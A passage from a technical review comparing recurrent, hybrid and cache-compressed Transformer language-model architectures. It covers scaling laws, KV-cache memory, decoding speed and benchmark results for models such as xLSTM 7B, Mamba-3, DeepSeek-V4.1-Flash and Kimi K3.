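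The training recipe can matter a great deal for a recurrent model. Falcon-Mamba's average rose from 0.248 before the final phase of training to 0.290 after it, a larger change than the difference between xLSTM 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, Beck and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Waleffe and colleagues in which Mamba and Mamba-2 fell well behind Transformers at about this size, while a hybrid did better than both.

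### Loss at equal training compute

A leaderboard can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training data, so in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck and colleagues trained Transformers and xLSTM models on the same data with the same recipe. They did 292 training runs with Transformers and 380 with xLSTM, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

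The team counted each architecture's training operations in detail. A common estimate, six operations per parameter per token, leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens and would have hidden the difference under study. By the detailed count, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget tested, across nearly five orders of magnitude.

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best balance, the team fixed the budget, varied the model size and looked for the size with the lowest loss. With a context of 8,192 tokens (the length of the training sequences), the best number of parameters N for a budget of H operations followed these curves:

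Transformer: N = 0.0023 × H^0.575

xLSTM: N = 0.012 × H^0.547

With 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the largest budget in this part of the study, the best Transformer had about 2.0 billion parameters and the best xLSTM about 2.8 billion. When the team plotted loss against size, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line, so a Transformer and an xLSTM of the same size had about the same loss if each had its ideal amount of training. The xLSTM needed less computation to reach that loss.

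| Parameters | Transformer: operations | xLSTM: operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.24 × 10¹⁸ | 1.33 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 1.78 × 10²⁰ | 8.97 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 |
| 8 billion | 6.62 × 10²¹ | 4.01 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| 175 billion | 1.42 × 10²⁴ | 1.13 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |

The saving shrinks as models grow, partly because attention's comparisons take a smaller share of the total computation in a wider network. The comparisons grow in proportion to the network's width, while the weight multiplications grow with the square of the width. The last two rows are extrapolations. If the two curves are extended further, they meet at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 400 times as many as in the study's largest run. This is not a forecast, because small errors in the exponents would move that point a long way. Still, the study's evidence for an advantage is strongest for small models.

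A second set of runs supports the same conclusion. Developers usually train small models on far more text than the ideal balance suggests, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. xLSTM 7B, for example, was trained on about 335 tokens per parameter, compared with an often-quoted ideal of about 22. Beck and colleagues fitted loss as a constant times C^−η, where C is the training compute, at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. For xLSTM, η stayed between 0.046 and 0.047 from 22 to 1,100 tokens per parameter, so loss kept falling with compute at about the same rate even when small models were trained on far more text than the ideal. The Transformer's exponent was slightly higher, between 0.047 and 0.050, at each ratio where the team measured both, so its loss fell marginally faster. For both architectures, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%.

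### Longer contexts

Longer training sequences favour the recurrent model. The team repeated the search for the best model size at sequence lengths of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. At a fixed budget, the best Transformer became considerably smaller as sequences got longer, because attention used more of the budget, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. The next table gives the fitted results for a 1-billion-parameter model. Dividing the total computation by the fitted number of training tokens gives the operations per token.

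| Training context | Transformer: operations | Per token | xLSTM: operations | Per token | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 5.9 billion | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.5 billion | 1.8 |
| 8,192 | 1.76 × 10²⁰ | 7.8 billion | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 billion | 1.9 |
| 16,384 | 2.39 × 10²⁰ | 10.6 billion | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 billion | 2.6 |

Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTM does better because its recurrence takes less computation than attention, which leaves more of the compute budget for a larger network. The per-token columns support this at a context length of 16,384 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, however, the two architectures do almost the same amount of computation per token, and the xLSTM still needs only 57% of the Transformer's total. Most of that reduction comes from a smaller optimal number of training tokens, 15 billion instead of 24.6 billion, which a difference in computation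 per token doesn't explain. Either the mLSTM learns more from each token at this scale, or the fits, which rest on fewer runs than the main one, are imprecise.

The study measured only loss on one dataset, not performance on tasks. Because loss is averaged over all tokens, a model can do well on it while failing at the few tokens that require an exact detail from much earlier. The Transformers used the older Llama 2 design, in which heads don't share keys and values. That makes little difference to training compute, but it makes the cache larger in the speed tests. In those tests, xLSTM took 30 to 50% less time than a Transformer of the same size to produce the first token after a 16,000-token prompt.

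Smaller experiments also show that other recurrent layers can match Transformers trained on the same data. Lahoti and colleagues trained models of four sizes on 100 billion tokens each. The standard Mamba-3 had a higher average accuracy than the Transformer at every size, though never by more than 1.6 points. At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 scored 56.4% and the Transformer scored 55.4%.

### Mamba-3 against an optimised Transformer

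A fairer speed test runs the Transformer on software built for it. Lahoti and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, whose heads do share keys and values, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They compared it with 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent models on one H100, with 128 sequences at a time. The prompt and the output each had the given length. The times below are in seconds, for the standard version of Mamba-3.

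| Prompt and output, tokens each | Prefill, Llama | Prefill, Mamba-3 | Prefill and decoding, Llama | Prefill and decoding, Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.45 | 4.39 |
| 1,024 | 0.52 | 1.01 | 9.60 | 8.78 |
| 2,048 | 1.08 | 2.02 | 20.37 | 17.57 |
| 4,096 | 2.08 | 4.01 | 58.64 | 35.11 |
| 16,384 | 12.17 | 16.22 | 976.50 | 140.61 |

At 512 tokens, Mamba-3 and Llama take nearly the same time. At 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 finishes in about a seventh of the time Llama takes. Mamba-3's total time grows in proportion to the length, while Llama's grows much faster once the caches account for most of the memory traffic.

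The figure of 976.50 seconds is eight times the measured time for 16 sequences, because the caches for all 128 didn't fit in memory. This estimate is probably somewhat too high. Llama's decoding time rises 17-fold between the last two rows for outputs four times as long, and even purely quadratic growth would give only 16-fold. Eight separate batches also read the model's weights eight times at every step, while larger batches would read them less often. Lowering the estimate by 10 to 15% would still leave Mamba-3 about six times as fast. The lack of memory is also a real disadvantage, since a server with this GPU would have to process the sequences in several rounds.

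Mamba-3 read prompts more slowly than the Transformer at every length, partly because it is larger. The gap narrows at 16,384 tokens, where the quadratic growth of attention starts to slow the Transformer noticeably. With a 4,096-token prompt, the Transformer starts generating almost two seconds earlier, but its steps average 13.8 milliseconds over the whole run, compared with 7.6 for Mamba-3. The recurrent model therefore needs at least 300 output tokens to catch up. Lahoti and colleagues' result supports purely recurrent models for long reasoning, but not for the common request with a long prompt and a short answer.

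They also didn't compare the accuracy of these two models. Llama 3.2 1B is a released product that had much more training than the experimental Mamba-3 models, so the table doesn't show how many correct answers either would produce in that time.

### How large purely recurrent models have become

The largest model trained from the start as a purely recurrent network appears to be the 14-billion-parameter version of RWKV-4, which the RWKV project released in 2023. The European Open Source AI Index's *RWKV* page lists a version of RWKV-7 with 13.3 billion parameters, dated 30 November 2025. The largest model that Peng and colleagues trained for the RWKV-7 paper had only 2.9 billion. An official release from August 2026 has 7.2 billion, and the project describes it as a base model for fine-tuning, with reasoning data already included in its training mixture.

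Larger recurrent models exist, but they began as Transformers. *RADLADS* describes a method that replaces a trained Transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones, then uses distillation to train the new model to reproduce the original's behaviour. The paper converts Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The conversion took 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original models had trained on, and cost under $2,000 for the largest. The paper reports that quality remained close to that of the original. A recurrent network with 72 billion parameters can therefore work well, but this doesn't show that one could learn as much from scratch, because the converted model inherits what the Transformer learned with attention.

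Money is probably one reason recurrent models trained from scratch have hardly grown since 2023. A model ten times the size of xLSTM 7B, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 100 times the computation, which is hard for a university group or an open-source project to pay for. Researchers still first test new recurrent layers at a far smaller scale. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (October 2026) compares several of them with a Transformer at about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, much like the Mamba-3 experiments.

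The choices of richer developers are harder to dismiss. NVIDIA, Tencent and the Kimi team have all trained large models with recurrent layers, and they kept some attention even though they had the software and experience to leave it out. This suggests that they expected a purely recurrent model to lose something they cared about, though that expectation is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be. Without a large purely recurrent model trained from scratch, any claim about whether pure recurrence can keep up at the frontier rests on extrapolation from small models.

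### Phones, robots and other small devices

Proponents of purely recurrent models also point to small devices. A phone has little memory and usually generates text for one user, so it can't share each read of the weights across a batch of requests. Beck and colleagues name such devices as a main use for xLSTM 7B, and they ran most of their speed tests with a batch size of 1 to imitate them.

Developers normally compress the weights for this purpose. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B's weights take about 4 GB. A cache for 32,768 tokens in the usual 16-bit format takes another 4.3 GB, more than the model itself, and many phones don't have that much memory to spare. xLSTM 7B's weights would take about 3.4 GB, plus 0.13 GB for the state. Compression also lowers the context length at which reading the cache takes as long as reading the weights, from about 122,000 tokens to about 30,000. In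 short chats, a recurrent model still offers little speed advantage, because the weights account for nearly all the memory traffic in both models.

For robots, consistent timing may matter more than average speed, because a controller has to produce each action before a deadline, and that is easier to guarantee when every step takes the same time. Beck and colleagues mention earlier work that applied xLSTM to robotics with good results. But they report their language model's speed only on an H100, which has far more memory bandwidth than any phone or robot.

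RWKV has gone further in supporting everyday hardware. The project offers an app for Android and iOS, and software that runs compressed models on graphics chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, the project reports more than 10,250 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The card generated 960 sequences at once, at about 11 tokens per second each. With the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 8B loaded, the same card would have room for about 122,000 tokens of cache, or 127 tokens for each of 960 sequences. That comparison assumes a full 16-bit cache. A Transformer could use less memory by storing its keys and values in fewer bits or keeping only the most recent ones.

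## The case for Transformers with smaller caches

Developers who keep attention agree with advocates of recurrent models that attention limits test-time compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes attention's quadratic complexity as a fundamental constraint. But these developers prefer to shrink the cache rather than remove it, to keep exact access to earlier text.

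*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the part of its model's cache that grows with the sequence takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. The reduction comes from several methods whose effects multiply. Most of them reduce what the GPU stores, but sparse attention reduces only what it reads at each step, so it speeds up decoding without letting more sequences fit in memory.

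### Fewer numbers per token

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B puts four query heads in each group, which cuts its cache to a quarter of what it would be without sharing, or 131,072 bytes per token. If all 32 query heads shared a single set, the cache would shrink to 16,384 bytes per token, but they would all search the same keys.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores little while letting the heads differ. Each layer compresses a token's vector into a latent vector c of 512 numbers and stores only that. Every head has a matrix W that would turn c into the head's own key, but the layer never has to compute the key, because

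q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

The layer transforms the query once and compares it directly with the stored latent vectors. For values, it sums the latent vectors and then converts the sum. It also stores 64 numbers for rotary position embedding, because that rotation differs from token to token and can't be part of the single query transformation.

Raschka calculates that the 61 layers of DeepSeek V3 need 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes of cache per token. The same layers with 8 key–value heads of length 128 would need 249,856 bytes, 3.6 times as much.

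### Fewer tokens and fewer caches

A sliding-window layer deletes a token's key and value once the token falls outside the window. Gemma 4 31B has 50 such layers and 10 global layers, which keep every token's key and value. By Raschka's figures, the windowed layers account for 819,200 of the 870,400 bytes that each new token adds, so the cache grows 94% more slowly once the windows are full. With a window of 1,024 tokens, for example, the cache for a 100,000-token text would take about 6 GB instead of 87 GB. Only the global layers can directly look up text outside the window.

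DeepSeek-V4 keeps the older text in its cache but merges the entries. Some layers combine the entries of every 4 tokens into one weighted sum, and others combine those of every 128. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for a text of a million tokens, the cache is 10% of the size of its predecessor's and about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with 8 key–value heads. Merging means the model can't retrieve one old token's entry separately from its neighbours', although every layer also keeps a short window of recent tokens uncompressed.

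DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash relies more on sharing caches between layers. Of its 40 layers, 38 attend to the whole text, but they use only four caches. Three of these serve the first half of the network, and each holds one entry for every two tokens. The fourth serves the second half and holds one entry for every token. That makes 3/2 + 1 = 2.5 entries per token, each with 512 numbers for attention and 128 for a search index. At 2 bytes per number, this gives the 3,200 bytes per token mentioned earlier.

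### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation stores each number with less precision. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache, and going to 4 would quarter it if the format didn't also need scale factors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 4-bit numbers with an 8-bit scale for every 16 of them, so the 512 attention numbers in each entry take 288 bytes. The index numbers take another 68 bytes in a similar format, which brings each entry to 356 bytes. At 2.5 entries per token, this gives the 890 bytes per token.

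Rounding this coarse can degrade a model that wasn't trained with it, so DeepSeek simulated it during training and found only a marginal loss of performance. The lab kept the sliding-window cache at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to rounding.

### Sparse attention

A sparse attention layer has to choose which of the stored tokens to read. In the method that Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, developed for the Chinese company MiniMax, each layer stores a small extra index key for every token. At each step, the layer:

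1. compares special index queries with all the index keys;
2. gives each block of 128 tokens the score of its best match;
3. selects 16 blocks for each group of query heads, always including the current one;
4. runs ordinary attention on those blocks, at most 2,048 tokens.

The layer selects blocks anew for each query, so a token it skips now remains available later. The usual training signal can't improve the index because choosing blocks is an all-or-nothing decision, so Lai and colleagues train the index to imitate how the main attention distributes its weights.

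Lai and colleagues trained two 109-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens each, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 77.5 on RULER, a retrieval test, at 32,000 tokens. The full-attention model scored 67.0 and 75.0. A third model, converted from full to sparse attention late in training, nearly matched full attention at 128,000 tokens but lost 2.1 points on finding and ranking relevant passages. They leave the remaining gap in long-context retrieval to future work.

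For a text of a million tokens, the method needs 28.4 times less attention arithmetic per token than full attention. By the paper's formulas, the saving can't exceed 32-fold, because comparing the index keys takes 1/32 of the arithmetic of full attention at any length.

Decoding ran 7.6 times as fast. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap between 7.6 and 28.4 to the overhead of selection and to irregular memory access, but the amount of data read may explain most of it. In each layer, full attention in this model reads 1,024 numbers per earlier token, and the sparse version still reads an index key of 128 numbers per token. If both use the same precision, reading the index keys limits the speedup to eightfold.

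The index also takes up memory. DeepSeek V3.2 added sparse attention to the V3 design, and Raschka calculates that this increased the cache by 22% at 16-bit precision, to 85,888 bytes per token. A GPU can therefore hold fewer sequences than it could with V3.

| Method | Stored cache | Data read per step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared heads | smaller | smaller | 4-fold in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Latent vectors | smaller | smaller | 3.6-fold in DeepSeek V3, compared with 8 key–value heads |
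| Sliding window | stops growing | stops growing | 50 of 60 layers in Gemma 4 31B |
| Merged tokens | smaller | smaller | 4 or 128 tokens per entry in DeepSeek-V4 |
| Caches shared between layers | smaller | about the same | 4 caches for 38 layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Fewer bits | smaller | smaller | 3.6-fold from 16 bits to 4 bits plus scales |
| Sparse attention | slightly larger | much smaller | 2,048 tokens per group of heads in MiniMax's method |

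### How the cache changes the best test-time budget

Earlier studies of test-time compute mostly counted arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, also count memory access. They multiply the bytes read from the cache by I, the GPU's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. For N attempts of L tokens each, after a short prompt, the cost is

cost = 2NPL + rNDL² + I·NDL²

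where P is the number of parameters, D is how many numbers the cache stores per token, and r is the number of query heads per key–value head. The three terms are the arithmetic on the weights, the arithmetic of attention and the reading of the cache. The formula leaves out reading the weights, on the assumption that a large batch shares that cost.

When Qwen3 8B writes 32,768 tokens on a B200, for which I is about 292, the two attention terms together come to roughly 45 times the arithmetic on the weights. Almost all of that total comes from reading the cache, which a count of arithmetic alone would leave out.

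Counting memory access matters most for small models, whose caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, about three times the size of its weights, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB. A 14-billion-parameter model does as much arithmetic to generate 8,000 tokens as a 4-billion-parameter model does to generate 24,000. When Sadhukhan and colleagues also count memory access, the smaller model can generate only 9,000 tokens for the same total, which makes it much harder for it to compensate by generating more tokens.

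On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they found that a developer using Qwen3 models should use a larger budget first for a bigger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then for longer reasoning or more attempts. The threshold was 7 billion for a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the exact figure depends on the models.

Sparse attention makes small models worth using again, because if each step reads at most B tokens, the L² term in the compute formula becomes L × B. Extra compute is then best used mostly to generate more tokens. For repeated attempts by Qwen3-8B, the best allocation for each doubling of compute was 1.74 times as many generated tokens but only 1.18 times as many tokens read per step.

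The paper's headline gains, up to 60 percentage points on small budgets and about 5 on large ones, are upper bounds because they assume that the model finds the most relevant tokens with no overhead and that someone has chosen the best settings for each problem. A practical version that selects whole blocks gained 45 points on small budgets and matched full attention's accuracy with 8.58 times fewer resources. A plain sliding window did much worse, which suggests that long reasoning needs particular earlier passages, not just recent ones.

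The cost formula also leaves out the memory the caches occupy, which sparse attention wouldn't reduce. One of the paper's throughput estimates is for 2,048 sequences of 32,768 tokens each. For Qwen3-0.6B, their caches would take about 7 TB, more than six times the memory of a server with eight H200 GPUs.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax's large models MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-M1, both from 2025, used mostly linear attention, with full attention in some layers. In October 2025 the company released MiniMax-M2, a 230-billion-parameter model with full attention in all 62 layers.

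Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The earlier mixed design had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine several facts. The team developed a test for this weakness and improved the mixed model until it seemed to catch up. They didn't know whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether there were other weaknesses they had missed. Finding out would have taken a lot of compute, which efficient attention was supposed to save.

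Sun also described practical problems. Many linear attention layers are memory-bound even in training. Their states are far more sensitive to low precision than a cache is, and rounding errors had already caused serious trouble in M1's reinforcement learning. Serving software also lacked good support for reusing the states of earlier prompts and for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Sun considered all of these problems solvable and estimated that linear attention should in theory become more efficient than full attention at only a few thousand tokens.

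MiniMax also tried using sliding windows for some of the attention in M2, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares this version with full attention. The table gives some of the scores, the first four from before fine-tuning and the rest from after.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
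| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Translation using a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service agent, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service agent, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

Scores on the short tests hardly changed, but scores on the long retrieval and translation tests got much worse. Results for agents were mixed. MiniMax had added the windows to a model already trained with full attention, and Sun suspected that the heads responsible for retrieval form early in training and can't adapt later. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against models that use windows from the start, as Gemma does.

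It also doesn't address linear attention. Sun gives no scores for the multi-hop weakness, and the technical report's comparison covers only sliding windows. Some readers still took M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. tscholak (2025) objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said so. tscholak's team was building hybrid models and had a stake in the answer, but Sun's post supports the objection. Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow with longer texts.

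MiniMax's next design reduced the computation attention needs but not the storage, and it did not go back to compressing the past into a recurrent state. MiniMax-M3, which SemiAnalysis dates to 1 June 2026, has 3 layers with full attention and 57 with the sparse attention of Lai and colleagues, and accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

### The leading models, and a test at 100,000 tokens

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of 22 September 2026. Six have attention in every layer: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3, K2-Horizon, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiniMax-M3. Only K2-Horizon uses plain full attention with shared heads throughout. The other five, including Kimi K3 and three from the Qwen3.8 series, mix attention with recurrent layers, so none of the eleven is purely recurrent.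 Tan and colleagues caution that a model's rank also depends on its size and training, so the list shows what successful developers chose, not which design is better.

All of these caches still grow with the text, which favors recurrent models, but how much that matters depends on how fast they grow. The next table compares several models at 100,000 tokens, about the length of the longest reasoning traces described earlier. The last column shows 64 GB divided by the memory per sequence. Llama 3.1 8B leaves roughly that much memory free on an H100. The larger models need many GPUs for their weights, so for them the column only compares cache sizes.

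| Model | Growth per token | Memory at 100,000 tokens | Sequences in 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 bytes | 13.1 GB | 4 |
| LongCat-2.5 | 97,280 bytes | 9.7 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95,232 bytes | 9.5 GB | 6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 82,688 bytes | 8.3 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,848 bytes | 0.98 GB | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.089 GB | 719 |
| xLSTM 7B | 0 | 0.134 GB | 476 |

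The growth rates above DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's follow Raschka's formulas and assume 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's cache in 8 bits, so its real cache is about half the calculated size. GLM-5.3 has the same basic design as GLM-5.2. If MiniMax-M3's heads match those of the 109-billion-parameter test model, it would need about 137,000 bytes per token, slightly more than Llama.

The reply holds against most of these models. Llama, LongCat, GLM and Mistral need 60 to 100 times as much memory per sequence as xLSTM 7B, even though all but Llama use both latent vectors and sparse attention.

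The exception is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose growing cache at 100,000 tokens is a third smaller than xLSTM 7B's fixed state, although the model has about 80 times as many parameters. The cache and the state are the same size at about 151,000 tokens. The sliding windows add a fixed amount, probably a few megabytes. If xLSTM 7B could store its state in 16 bits without losing accuracy, the state would shrink to 67 MB and the two would match at about 75,000 tokens. At a million tokens, DeepSeek's cache takes 890 MB, and the recurrent state is smaller at either precision.

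Computation per token also grows little with context length. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens adds only a quarter to the arithmetic in each decoding step, with low-precision operations given less weight. For reasoning traces of the lengths common in 2026, constant memory is therefore no longer a clear advantage over Transformers with the most compressed caches.

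The effect of this compression on accuracy is harder to determine. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash outperforms DeepSeek-V4-Flash while using a quarter of the cache per token, but it also has about twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those advantages could hide a loss of accuracy from the smaller cache.

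## The case for mixing recurrent and attention layers

A hybrid model confines the growing cache to a few attention layers. Even Lahoti and colleagues expect their own recurrent layers to be used mostly in such models.

The argument for hybrids is that most tokens can be predicted without looking up text from far back. They follow from recent text and the general subject, which a recurrent state can hold. When a model does need a lookup, for example to repeat a variable name from 20,000 tokens earlier while writing code, a single attention layer can find the name and add it to the current token's vector. Every later layer, recurrent or not, can then use it. If this is right, attention in every layer stores many more copies of the past than the model needs.

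### The gap that attention closes

In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Mamba, Mamba-2, Transformer and hybrid models on the same data. The pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models matched the Transformer on many tasks, but did worse on tasks that required learning from examples in the prompt or copying from it, such as finding one number in a long phone book. A hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The team predicted that the hybrid could generate text up to eight times as fast as the Transformer.

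The weakness of pure recurrence also appears in smaller and newer models. Li, Trockman and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Mixer Models*, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. On general language tasks, the Transformer averaged 55.6%, Mamba-2 55.7% and Gated DeltaNet 56.6%. On six tests of retrieving facts from a given text, the Transformer averaged 42.6%, Mamba-2 30.4% and Gated DeltaNet 32.8%. The texts were at most about 2,000 tokens long, far shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

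### What a 3:1 or 7:1 mixture saves

Developers describe a hybrid by its ratio of recurrent to attention layers. At 3:1, a quarter of these layers use attention, and at 7:1, an eighth. The memory for one sequence of T tokens is

attention layers × cache bytes per token in each × T + recurrent layers × state bytes in each

The first term still grows with the text, but more slowly. To see by how much, we can combine layers from earlier examples into a hypothetical 32-layer model. Each attention layer comes from Llama 3.1 8B and stores 4,096 bytes per token. Each recurrent layer comes from xLSTM 7B and has a 4.2 MB state.

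| Tokens | Attention only | 3:1 | 7:1 | Recurrent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.13 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 8,192 | 1.07 GB | 0.37 GB | 0.25 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 32,768 | 4.29 GB | 1.17 GB | 0.65 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 4.40 GB | 2.26 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 137 GB | 34.5 GB | 17.3 GB | 0.13 GB |

Mixing recurrent and attention layers saves no memory at first, but as the text gets longer the saving approaches fourfold with three recurrent layers per attention layer, and eightfold with seven. With 64 GB free, a GPU could hold 14 sequences of 32,768 tokens with attention only, 54 at the 3:1 ratio, 97 at 7:1 and 476 with recurrence only.

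The 3:1 hybrid reduces memory use by a constant factor, but its memory still grows with the length of the text. It needs about as much memory at 131,072 tokens as the Transformer needs at 32,768, so if reasoning traces become four times as long, a server running the hybrid will need about as much memory as the Transformer did before. A purely recurrent model uses the same amount of memory however long the trace is.

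The effect on speed is smaller than the effect on memory. For 14 sequences at 32,768 tokens, the minimum time per decoding step on an H100 falls from 22.7 milliseconds with attention layers alone to 10.1 at 3:1 and 8.0 at 7:1, assuming 16 GB of weights. Moving from 3:1 to 7:1 nearly doubles the number of sequences that fit but shortens the step by only a fifth, because by then the weights account for most of the memory traffic.

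### Ratio and placement

Fewer attention layers mean a smaller cache, so the best ratio depends on how few a model can have before its quality suffers. The most direct test comes from *Kimi Linear*, a 2025 report by the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Of the ratios the lab tested, 3:1 recurrent to attention layers gave the lowest validation loss. A 7:1 model fitted its training data about equally well but did worse on new text, and a 1:1 model was no better despite its larger cache.

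Several later models use a ratio of 3:1 or close to it. That ratio may not be best for every purpose, because validation loss hardly reflects the few tokens that need an exact lookup.

Most developers spread the attention layers evenly through the network. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest design, the configuration that SemiAnalysis quotes puts attention in every fourth layer up to layer 92, and also in the last layer, 93. Even spacing lets the recurrent layers process what one attention layer has retrieved before the next attention layer searches for something that depends on it. A question that requires several such lookups in a row needs several attention layers or several generated tokens. This may be why MiniMax's earlier hybrid, which had few attention layers, had trouble combining facts.

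Some hybrids run attention and recurrence side by side within one layer and combine the outputs, as Li and colleagues note. Each such layer needs a cache, so these models save memory only if the attention part is small.

### Position without position encoding

Transformers usually encode each token's position explicitly, for example with rotary position embedding. A hybrid can omit this encoding. In a recurrent layer, an old entry has passed through more forget gates and overwrites than a recent one, so the layer's output already reflects order and distance.

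K3 has no explicit position encoding in any layer. Its first three layers are recurrent, so the tokens already carry information about their order when they reach the first attention layer. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that other recent designs had dropped position encoding only in their global attention layers, and that K3 is the first near-frontier model he knows of that drops it everywhere.

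Other hybrids keep rotary embeddings in their attention layers. These embeddings are tuned to the text lengths seen in training, so developers adjust them when extending a model to longer texts. Hybrids have fewer layers to adjust than Transformers because their recurrent layers have no rotary embeddings.

### A finer forget gate

The recurrent layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which modifies the Gated DeltaNet update:

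Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here the decay αₜ has one number for each row of the state, as in RWKV-7, whereas Gated DeltaNet has one number per head. Each of K3's heads has 128 rows, so the layer computes 128 decay rates per head from the current token. One row can keep a fact for thousands of tokens while another loses its contents almost immediately.

Fast forgetting causes numerical trouble in training because the chunkwise algorithm divides keys by the accumulated decay, which gives enormous results when that decay is tiny. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical post from the developers of the open-source serving program, explains that K3 therefore limits the decay so that every row keeps at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its contents at each step. With that limit, the whole attention-like part of the algorithm can run on tensor cores, which wasn't possible in Kimi Linear. K3's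 βₜ stays between 0 and 1, so the update has no negative eigenvalues and these layers can't track parity.

KDA's finer gate seems to improve results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another 3:1 hybrid and reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02. Scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 points on MMLU-Pro with written reasoning. Gains of this size from changing only the recurrent layers suggest that attention doesn't make up for all of their weaknesses.

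### MiniMax-M1, Qwen and Nemotron

MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters that MiniMax released in June 2025, was an early large hybrid. One softmax attention layer follows every seven layers of lightning attention, an efficient version of linear attention. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs a quarter as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens.

While MiniMax went back to full attention with M2, Alibaba's Qwen team moved towards hybrids. Its earlier Qwen3 models were ordinary Transformers, but Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. It is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward parts consist of many separate networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. The team has kept the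 hybrid design in later series, including the Qwen3.8 models in Tan and colleagues' list of leading open-weight models.

NVIDIA's hybrid models use fewer attention layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H, from 2025, has 4 attention layers out of 52, nearly the same layout as Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid. Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers. NVIDIA reported that, with an 8,000-token prompt and a 16,000-token output, Nemotron 3 Nano generated text up to 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Transformer that also uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

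### The controlled test in Kimi Linear

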